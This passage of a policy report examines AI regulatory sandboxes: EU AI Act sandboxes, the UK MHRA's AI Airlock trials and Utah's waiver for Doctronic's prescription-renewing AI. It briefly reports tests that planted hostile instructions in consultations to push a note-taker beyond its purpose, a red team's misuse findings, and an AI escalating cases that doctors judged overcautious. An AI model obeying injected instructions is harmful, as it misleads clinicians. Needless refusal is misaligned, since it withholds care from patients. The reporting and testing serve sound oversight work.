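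The implementing regulation mostly addresses coordination. It sets common selection criteria, and authorities should use the AI Board's templates unless a project strictly needs something different. The Commission wants countries to recognise the results of one another's trials. When an authority publishes an exit report, it must use an official EU language, preferably one that many foreign providers understand. These measures make it harder for providers to shop around between countries, though authorities may still add their own criteria if they can justify them.

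The regulation does less to address authorities' limited capacity. An authority may consider its own resources when deciding how many applicants to admit, and may concentrate on a few sectors at a time. It can also send participants to EU-funded testing centres and set up a joint sandbox with a neighbour. These are sensible ways to ration scarce expertise, but they will not increase it much.

In a separate measure on 4 December 2026, the member states agreed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes of every kind. Under it, governments should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidential information, and have procedures for stopping harmful experiments. It also encourages cross-border trials and joint guidance on how to evaluate them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.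 According to the announcement reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), the Commission intended its proposal for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so the recommendation adds little to the AI Act's own sandboxes.

The recommendation may matter more for AI products whose main obstacle is a law other than the AI Act, because its sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. For example, a national sandbox with an experimentation clause could lift a rule that reserves tax advice for qualified humans. An AI Act sandbox could not, though it could help the maker of a tax-advice program document its software. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and cases like this would test whether it can.

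### What would the authority actually test?

The Act requires few specific technical tests inside a sandbox. Under Article 58, sandboxes should support the development of tools for measuring qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but a provider may enter one for legal advice alone. Buscemi and colleagues try to turn these provisions into a working procedure. They break a trial into 29 activities, from the first guidance before an application to monitoring after exit, and derive 15 requirements for the test environment. For high-risk systems, they link each requirement to the provider's duties under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

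Their framework has two versions. In the "core" version, the authority helps the provider work out its risk category and its route to conformity, using test results the provider may already have. The "extended" version adds hands-on testing by technical experts for problems such as bias or weak security. EUSAIR, a European project on AI sandboxes, makes much the same division. The core version is cheaper, but the authority depends more on evidence the provider chose and produced.

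Buscemi and colleagues also outline the Sandbox Configurator, open-source software that would assemble a suitable test environment for each trial. If it works, an authority in Riga could rerun a test from Madrid, so recognising another country's results would rely much less on trust. Software can measure how much more often a hiring tool rejects women than men, but someone still has to decide legal questions such as how large a gap the Act permits. When Buscemi and colleagues wrote, there were no official technical guidelines or harmonised standards to consult.

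### Frontier models and the products built on them

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products with a model inside. Its sandboxes are for systems. General-purpose models, including frontier models, fall under separate rules, and only the Commission supervises them. None of the Spanish systems that Ahern describes is a general-purpose model.

The Omnibus allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems that the Office supervises. With some exceptions, these are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Frontier developers could therefore enter some systems built on their models, but not the models themselves. For example, a new assistant that OpenAI built on its own model could qualify, while a start-up's recruitment tool built on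 the same model would normally go to a national sandbox.

Frontier developers may not take part. The AI Office can choose whether to open this sandbox, and if it does, small and medium-sized companies get priority. The trial would also cover a particular product under an agreed testing plan. Testing OpenAI's assistant would reveal something about the underlying model, especially if the experts looked for dangerous behaviour, but the plan could equally be limited to checking whether the assistant labels its output properly. A regulator could not learn from an exit report on labelling whether the model can help someone break into a power company's network.

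National sandboxes could get some information about frontier models through the firms that build on them. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A start-up in a sandbox could use that agreement to answer an authority's questions about the model. The authority would still learn about the model second-hand, from a customer with access to only part of what the developer knows.

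## The UK's sandbox for AI medical devices

Britain's medical regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024. According to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), the sandbox aims to test how AI medical devices perform against current regulation and to identify where the rules may need to change. This differs from the purpose of earlier sandboxes: the FCA opened its sandbox to bring new products to market, and the EU designed its own to help developers follow a new law.

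Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device under UK regulations from 2002. Its maker writes a statement of intended purpose, which determines whether the product is a device, which risk class it belongs to and what evidence it needs. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, generally certify their own products. For higher classes, an outside organisation called an approved body assesses whether the product conforms to the regulations. These rules assume that a product will keep working as it did when it was assessed, but a language model may answer the same question differently at different times, and its supplier may withdraw it.

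The Airlock suspends none of these rules, whereas Utah has waived medical licensing rules for an AI that renews prescriptions. Participants don't receive a certificate. In the first round, they signed terms that were not legally binding, and the agency did not review their technical files or see their test data. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency was looking for problems in the rules rather than judging the products.

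### From a question to a test

In the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025, applicants proposed the regulatory questions. About 40 applied in two weeks. The MHRA wanted new products that could benefit patients, raised a real regulatory problem and were ready to test. It shortlisted nine applicants and chose five, one of which then became insolvent. Applicants most often asked whether their product counted as a medical device, but the MHRA set that question aside because it lacked time and other regulators were already studying it. The four remaining products dealt with synthetic test data, invented content, explanations of AI output and monitoring after sale.

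For phase 2, the agency first picked three questions that the pilot had left unresolved, then chose products that would show different aspects of each.

Agency staff and the developer then write a testing plan with hypotheses and measures. Meanwhile, they look for gaps in the existing laws, standards and guidance. In the pilot, they listed 30 to 40 documents for each project and read five to ten closely.

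The tests take up to three forms. In a simulation workshop, regulators, doctors, approved bodies and patient representatives discuss realistic scenarios. In a virtual test, the developer runs the product on controlled data. In a real-world test, the product runs where it is meant to be used, but its output does not affect any patient's care. The definition of "real-world" in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) is broad enough to include old records and even synthetic data. Because the outputs do not affect care, the Airlock can test what a product writes about patients but not whether it improves their health.

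### SmartGuideline and invented content

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline software answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. Language models sometimes invent plausible details, an error known as hallucination. AutoMedica tries to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation. The software first looks up relevant passages in a fixed library, which consists of national guidelines and a standard drug reference, and the model then writes its answer from them.

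Doctors asked either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o randomly assigned clinical questions without knowing which system they were using, and people checked every response. The MHRA reports that in the main test SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, compared with 23 in 436 (5.3%) for ChatGPT-4o. Some of ChatGPT-4o's errors were false statements, while others were broadly correct statements with a wrong or non-existent source.

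No hallucinations in 436 answers does not mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is

$$(1-p)^{436}$$

which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 0.7%. The test therefore cannot rule out one hallucination in every 150 answers or so. ChatGPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so its error rate is a poor guide to current chatbots.

SmartGuideline's caution led it to leave questions unanswered, at least at first. An early version invented nothing in 413 answers but failed to respond to 35 questions, although it often had the information. The later version failed to respond to five of 436 questions, compared with three for ChatGPT-4o. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica gave these failures the lowest severity score, reasoning that a missing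 answer cannot mislead anyone. That score is reasonable if the doctor then opens the guideline, but less so if the doctor concludes that no guidance exists.

AutoMedica also asked 1,000 questions ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but they scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning. These scores are encouraging, but such measures can miss the differences that matter most in medicine. For example, they would rate two answers that differ only in a drug dose as almost identical.

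The agency concluded that its guidance should encourage retrieval, and that developers should check for new omissions whenever they adjust a model to reduce hallucinations.

### Philips and synthetic test data

Philips is developing AutoImpression, which writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. Testing it properly requires a wide range of reports, including some with unusual findings that are too rare in real collections. Philips therefore used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic reports in the format of real ones from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records.

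Good synthetic reports should read like real ones but describe different patients. To compare the medical content, Philips extracted diagnosis codes from the real and synthetic reports and found that their distributions differed noticeably. It also used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to turn each report into a list of numbers and measure how close each synthetic report was to its original. Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is the closest possible match. One radiologist could not tell the real reports from the synthetic ones.

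It was harder to show that these scores were meaningful. Two radiologists rated 20 pairs for similarity of content, and their average ratings correlated at 0.39 with the BioBERT scores. The 95% confidence interval, −0.06 to 0.71, includes zero, so there may have been no relationship. The radiologists also did not reliably agree with each other, and their scores for the professionalism of the language in the real reports were negatively correlated.

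Philips then used a language model to score the summaries. Two radiologists reviewed its scores for 70 of them and accepted 84% of the scores for clarity, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. The model often gave scores of nine. It also gave higher scores to summaries that made recommendations, even inappropriate ones, such as surgery that a radiologist would not normally suggest.

The MHRA worried about circularity, because a model that checks another model's work may share its weaknesses. It also noted that the study's language model had been trained on MIMIC-IV, which breaks the usual rule that training and test data stay separate. Nobody assessed whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically accurate. The study gives good reason for people to check synthetic data, but regulators could not yet use its scoring method to accept or reject a dataset.

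### Seven products and three questions

Phase 2 began in April 2025 and ended in spring 2026. The agency received 51 applications, about three quarters of them from small or very small firms, and chose seven products.

| Question | Product tested on data and in a workshop | Products discussed in a workshop only |
|---|---|---|
| How can a product be kept to its intended purpose? | TORTUS, which writes notes from medical consultations | Nu, a weight-loss coach from Numan |
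| How should makers measure AI that reads laboratory samples? | PANProfiler Colorectal, for bowel cancer | Octopath, for several cancers |
| How should makers monitor and update AI after sale? | Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising hospital notes | Eye2Gene, for inherited eye disease; DeepX AI, for skin lesions |

The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses, but the developers ran the tests and wrote up the results, which appear in the agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The developers had an interest in making their products look good, though several reported unfavourable results.

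### How a note-taker drifts into medicine

TORTUS listens to a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to write the clinical note. Its maker certifies it as a Class I device for documentation, and its intended purpose excludes replacing a clinician's decisions on diagnosis or treatment. The company wanted to know how often the notes went beyond that purpose.

It split each note into short chunks and checked each one against the transcript and anything the doctor had typed in. A second language model, GPT-5.2, then checked whether each unsupported chunk could change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect clinical decisions in some other way. If any chunk could, the whole note was counted as having drifted.

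TORTUS has two safeguards. The Shell looks for unsupported statements and removes or corrects them. The Context Guardrail screens text that the doctor types in, to block instructions such as a request for a treatment plan. The company reran real consultations with each safeguard on and off, without storing patient data or changing what the doctors saw:

| Safeguards active | Real notes with drift |
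|---|---|
| Neither | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 30% |
| The Shell only | 17% |
| Both | 20% |

The MHRA's main result was that drift fell from 39% to 20% with the safeguards on. Nearly all of that reduction came from the Shell, and the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in the statistical model. In virtual tests, where the company planted hostile instructions in every consultation, both safeguards helped and drift fell from 56% to 10%. Real doctors rarely give their note-taker such instructions, so a developer that had tested only with planted instructions would have overrated the Context Guardrail. This is one reason to interpret any pre-release test with care.

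Whether all of this counts as drift is debatable. One flagged sentence stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which nobody had said. That could mislead a doctor about a lung disease, but such an error does not by itself make the product a diagnostic device. The MHRA's case study report treats hallucinations as safety risks to control, and applies the idea of a wider intended purpose only to functions that a maker designs or tolerates. The 39% is therefore better read as the share of notes with at least one invented statement that might affect care. Even that depends on the judgement of GPT-5.2, which the company had no clinician-labelled notes to check against. The figure is still high for a type of product that makers certify themselves.

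Numan's coach raised the problem of drift by design, because each of its features could look minor alone, but together they made it look like a medical device. Workshop participants saw general advice on diet and exercise as harmless, but became less sure once the coach explained a user's own blood results, remembered earlier conversations and worked inside a clinical weight-loss service. Participants thought disclaimers were important in the abstract, but gave them much less weight once they saw what the product did.

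### When doctors stop checking

Makers of clinical AI often rely on a professional to catch errors. The MHRA warns that this check can weaken as users come to trust a product. When TORTUS's safeguards were on, 98.9% of the chunks in its real notes had support in the source material. Workshop participants expected users to read less carefully as a result, which is plausible, but phase 2 did not measure it. NHS England planned to test for over-reliance on Safe Summarisation but dropped the test because of time and because the tool had no established users.

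The best data come from the pilot. FAMOS, a dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, tracks how often clinicians agree with an AI system. Four people in Glasgow and four in Leeds read chest X-rays with AI suggestions, and the two sites had a similar mix of cases. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and sometimes worked at night or early in the morning. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all worked office hours.

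In its summary, the MHRA calls this "a pattern of over-reliance", a stronger claim than the interim results support. The study could not separate inexperience from tiredness, and one reader might account for much of the change. The trainees' growing agreement with the AI could also mean that they were learning when it was right. A more direct test would include known AI errors among the cases and count how many the readers caught.

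NHS England faced the same ambiguity in a related project, which tracked how much clinicians edited AI summaries before accepting them. Fewer edits might mean that clinicians were checking less carefully or that the tool had improved. The difference matters because some makers hope to reduce human review. DeepX, for example, used its workshop to explore whether a plan agreed in advance could let it phase out some clinician checks.

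### Significant to a statistician, or to a patient?

Safe Summarisation turns the notes from a hospital stay into a structured summary. NHS England wanted to know whether it could replace the underlying model under a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker sets out future updates and the checks they must pass. It switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both on the same two weeks of synthetic notes.

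A language model scored the summaries on qualities such as completeness and readability. NHS England compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_{3.7}(x) - F_{4.6}(x)|$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of summaries that score *x* or less. The gap needed for statistical significance shrinks as the sample grows, from about 0.19 with 100 summaries from each model to about 0.02 with 10,000, so in a national health service even a trivial difference would eventually become statistically significant.

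The newer model's summaries were more complete and concise but less readable. The team read examples and found that the model was packing in more information. The update would have failed under a strict reading of the team's own criteria, which required that no measure get significantly worse. The test could not show whether a doctor would prefer the fuller summary. NHS England concluded that automated measures can detect a change of model but that people have to decide what the change means. Completeness scores also varied widely when the team repeated the whole process 500 times on the same notes.

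More worryingly, in another test the measures did not detect a fictional disease that NHS England introduced halfway through a month of notes. The summarising model inferred the term's rough meaning from context, and the judging model had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. Completeness scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other clues. A hospital that relied on these scores might be alerted to a change in readability but not to a new disease.

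The MHRA therefore wants manufacturers to justify their alarm thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds. Draft regulations published in 2026 would put change control plans into UK law, but only for devices that an approved body oversees. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as Class I, so the regulations would not cover the plan it tested.

### Good conversations, slow guidance

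Evaluators from the University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people about the pilot. Participants valued its open, collaborative approach but wanted more time. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated phase 2, reported similar views. Participants praised the management and the chance to speak frankly with regulators, though some found the workshops too theoretical or felt that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts suggested allowing 6 to 12 months for testing, while the data tests in phase 2 took about five.

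The most consistent complaint was that the sandbox's findings had not yet become clear guidance. The pilot report made 40 recommendations in October 2025, including guidance on setting thresholds for monitoring AI. The phase 2 report made 31 more in June 2026, and many were again for the agency to write guidance, including on thresholds. The MHRA warns on the publication page for its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* that the report is not formal guidance, so developers cannot treat it as the regulator's settled view.

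Spain published guidelines eight months after its trial began. Its organisers had an easier task in one respect, because they were explaining an existing law while the MHRA was studying rules that the government was still rewriting. The Airlock has also been unusually open about its results, with the MHRA publishing enough detail for outsiders to see that a safeguard did not work or that a planned test never happened. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can keep its exit report private.

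Some of the delay is deliberate, because the agency is feeding the findings into a National Commission that it launched in September 2025 to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, according to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The commission's recommendations, due in 2026, will shape phase 3 of the Airlock, which the health department has funded for three years from April 2026. The MHRA plans better test environments and more flexible testing cycles, and promises to tie the results to specific regulatory actions. Participants want the Airlock to cover AI agents, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale next.

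## Utah's waiver for an AI that renews prescriptions

In Utah, a chatbot can assess whether a patient should get another 90 days of blood-pressure tablets. If the trial goes to plan, the chatbot will eventually send the prescription to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. State law reserves that decision for licensed professionals, but Utah has promised not to enforce the law against the chatbot's maker, Doctronic, during the trial. Utah is therefore a better example of what happens when a regulator sets the law aside than Britain's AI Airlock, which suspended no rules and kept its products' output out of patient care.

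Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox called the AI Learning Laboratory. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in any regulated field can apply if a Utah rule hinders them. Both the office and the agency that enforces the rule must sign any agreement to grant regulatory relief, which Utah calls "regulatory mitigation". The National Law Review reported that the office's first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

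Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Routine prescription renewals take up doctors' time, and some patients go without medicine while they wait for one, so Doctronic proposed that its AI take them over. It charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

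The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, it has signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. It runs for 12 months. The parties are the Office, Doctronic and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors and can discipline them.

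Under the regulatory relief in Schedule A, the Division will not act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals. It also will not enforce some telehealth rules, as long as the AI meets most of a telehealth provider's duties. For example, the AI does not have to give patients a medical record of the consultation, and following Doctronic's own workflow counts as documenting a patient's history and symptoms.

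The schedule also protects doctors. Each renewal goes out under a licensed physician's name. The Division will not discipline that physician for unprofessional conduct if the physician relies on the AI, acts only as the named prescriber and has no dealings with the patient. If a patient complains to the Division about the doctor named on the label, it may therefore have already promised not to act. The office states in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this protection.

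The relief covers only renewals under the agreed plan, and only while Doctronic keeps to the terms. Ordinary law still applies to the company's other services.

### What stays in force

Federal, state and local laws that the contract does not name still apply, including those on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Patients can still sue. The contract also requires Doctronic to protect data as if it were a state agency and bars it from selling users' data, even in anonymised form. Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their information and how to complain to the state. It also needs the office's permission to mention the agreement in advertising.

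The right to sue was less secure than the contract suggested, because Doctronic told users in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy raised this in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, months after the first patients had used the service. It proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. The office now states in its FAQ that participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves against it or set money aside.

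Doctronic reports to the office every month. It must give the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and extracts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm that it learns a renewal has caused. The contract requires the company to submit a final report within 30 days of the end of the waiver, a report that the authority writes in other sandboxes. The office must still audit participants by law, and it reports publicly to the legislature each November.

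Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the relief ends with it. This is the state's strongest power, because the state does not have to prove a breach to use it. But to use it well, the office has to find out when something is going wrong, and most of its information comes from Doctronic.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Doctronic wrote the testing plan, Schedule B. A patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The AI checks that the name matches, then searches Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.

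The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness or tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves a refill of 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the patient asks, a doctor takes over. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.

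Press accounts put the number of eligible drugs at 190 or 191, but the list in Schedule C has 192 numbered entries. The office later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital, leaving 190 entries.

The list includes blood thinners, antidepressants, diabetes tablets and steroids. The office wrote in its May memorandum that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it named kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposed blood tests before patients can keep renewing some blood thinners.

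This weakens the office's answer to a serious objection. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but a full health record would also show test results, new diagnoses and a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office admitted that this information matters most in chronic illness, which the trial covers. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or hold a free telehealth visit, but preferred to have the company recommend these steps and note why patients declined.

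The office's reasons were that the list already excluded the riskiest drugs and that other prescribers often lack full records too. A Utah pharmacist, for example, can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. A strict rule would also shut out many of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This point about access is a good one, but the exclusion of the riskiest drugs is a weaker reason than the office made it sound.

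### Two hundred and fifty of what?

Schedule B divides physician review into three phases. In phase 1, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase 2, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase 3, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

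Under the signed plan, phase 1 covers the first 250 patients in total, and phase 2 covers the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which an amendment now provides for. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

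The change makes phase 1 much longer. If the groups match the nine classes in Schedule C, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine can leave phase 1. The class that worries critics most, blood thinners and related drugs, may be among the last to leave because it has only five entries.

The plan lists things to measure, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't say what result on any of them would count as success. The office may consider phase 2 once the count reaches 250, but it has to use its own judgement to decide whether to proceed.

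### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a doctor. The physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

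None of the published accounts gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample only as small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages would work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, because they wanted more information |
| Escalated to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because they found it too cautious |

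The 65 cases matter most, because in phase 2 those renewals would go to the pharmacy before a doctor looked at them. The missing total number of recommendations also matters, because if the 91% comes from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%.

A second physician then reviewed only the disputed recommendations and usually agreed with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement to 97%, but reviewing only disputed cases could not have lowered the score. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. To measure that fairly, two physicians would have to review the same random sample of cases, including those the first had approved.

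The reviewers also worked from the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, a reviewer might approve a blood thinner for the same reason the AI did, and the patient would be at risk even though the two agreed. Doctors may also check less carefully once they get used to the AI being right, as in the British hospital trials.

The results support the state's description of the AI as cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomes this caution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would probably reduce the 87 overly cautious escalations, but it could also add to the 65, and the May results would no longer describe the system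 patients use.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

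An outside red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately tried to misuse the AI. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That answer is reasonable for phase 1, when a doctor sees every renewal. It will be less reassuring in phase 2, because the assurance about typical users doesn't cover people who set out to deceive the system.

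### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the Division on regulating doctors. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the members learned of the trial from the news in January, more than two months after the state signed the contract. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion. It argued mainly that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. It added that a patient who skips these checks may stay on a poor treatment for years.

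The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It offered to share data and involve the board in judging future proposals. It pointed out that only 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and suggested in a footnote that the board should have approved the letter in a public meeting.

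The reply addresses the immediate danger better than it addresses the board's complaint. Physician review made phase 1 fairly safe, but phase 1 is meant to test whether the state can do without that review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) accepted that AI could help with renewals but opposed autonomous ones until independent, peer-reviewed evidence showed that they were safe. It also argued that the evaluation should look for serious problems the AI had missed, not just measure its agreement with physicians.

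In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) quotes Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, who sees economic interests and fears about jobs behind the doctors' objections. Doctors do have something to lose, but Smith's example, a patient on blood thinners who has since developed a stomach ulcer, is a real danger whatever the motive for raising it. The office evidently agreed. Within weeks it dropped flecainide and proposed questions about bleeding before every blood-thinner renewal, a first supply of only 30 days and a physician visit at about day 90.

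### After twelve months

The original term ended in October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the office now says it may grant two. According to its FAQ, the office decides whether the programme continues, but it does not appear to have announced a decision publicly. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but this may refer only to the state's refusal in April.

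Phase 2 does not seem to have begun by the end of the term. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to Perrone. In October, doctors were still approving every recommendation, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state has started an independent evaluation, but no results appear to be public.

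On 5 October the office announced three more healthcare trials in the sandbox, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy, and Nolla Health will diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels. Nolla's AI can start a treatment, which Doctronic's cannot, though the drugs it prescribes carry less risk.

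The Nolla agreement fixes several weaknesses in the Doctronic one. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The office also requires the AI to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should stop a prescription. Doctronic's AI would fall short of the 95% requirement with 91% agreement or meet it with 97%, depending on how disagreements are counted, so the requirement also needs a rule for counting them. Outside evaluators will also review new proposals, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

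### Was it necessary to suspend the law?

Utah justifies regulatory relief with the usual argument for sandboxes, that rules written before a technology existed can block useful products without preventing any harm. The office also wants critics to compare the AI with the care patients get now. Some wait weeks for an appointment, and the office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. The trial can help only with the part of that problem caused by expired prescriptions, but a renewal within minutes does benefit a patient who has run out of tablets.

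Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AI might prescribe one day, but he told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch and was mostly taking the company at its word. Doctronic had offered a study by its own staff of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study gave little indication of whether the AI could detect when a long-standing prescription had become unsafe.

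Phase 1 supports Bressman's point. A licensed physician authorised every renewal, so the state could probably have gathered the same data without waiving the prescribing law, perhaps after adjusting a few telehealth rules. The company could have entered phase 1 as an ordinary telehealth service with an AI assistant and asked for the waiver once it had independent results. The waiver becomes essential in phase 2, because reviewing past decisions cannot show how patients and pharmacists behave when no doctor approves the renewal first.

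Utah could have agreed in advance to suspend the law if named outside reviewers found that the AI met a published standard. A company might not pay for phase 1 without some assurance that phase 2 is possible, but this conditional promise would have given much the same assurance. When the trial began, the contract already included the relief for autonomous renewals but not the standard for using it.

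The narrow exception could also grow. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned in a commentary cited by TechTarget that once a system is in place, its vendor may make substantial changes with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Under the contract, changes to the plan need written approval from the office's director, who must first consult the Division, but they do not need the medical board's consent or new testing.

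### The SANDBOX Act

Utah can suspend only its own law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medical devices, has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked it to authorise theirs. They regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states oversee, but some experts think the AI has become a medical device. If the FDA agrees with those experts, the Utah contract will not protect the company from the FDA.

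The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain temporary waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the bill as introduced, developers would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would consult the agencies whose rules they wanted waived. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed. Cruz argues that existing rules hold American developers back in their competition with China.

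Ten years is a long time for a trial, given that Utah allows at most three years, even with both extensions, and Doctronic's original plan needed only 1,250 patients to move from full review to spot checks. An exemption that long would start to look like a separate set of rules for one company. The main public benefit of suspending a rule is that it leads to a decision about whether the rule should change, and repeated renewals would reduce the pressure to make that decision.

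The bill might not solve Doctronic's federal problem either. It covers regulations, which agencies write, while much of the FDA's authority over devices comes from statutes passed by Congress.

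## Military notifications and biological weapons declarations

Utah can end Doctronic's trial at any time. No authority has that power over rival states, so they depend on what they can learn about each other. European states have exchanged notices of military exercises since the 1970s and later added inspections to check them. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, submit yearly declarations that nobody checks.

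### From Helsinki to Vienna

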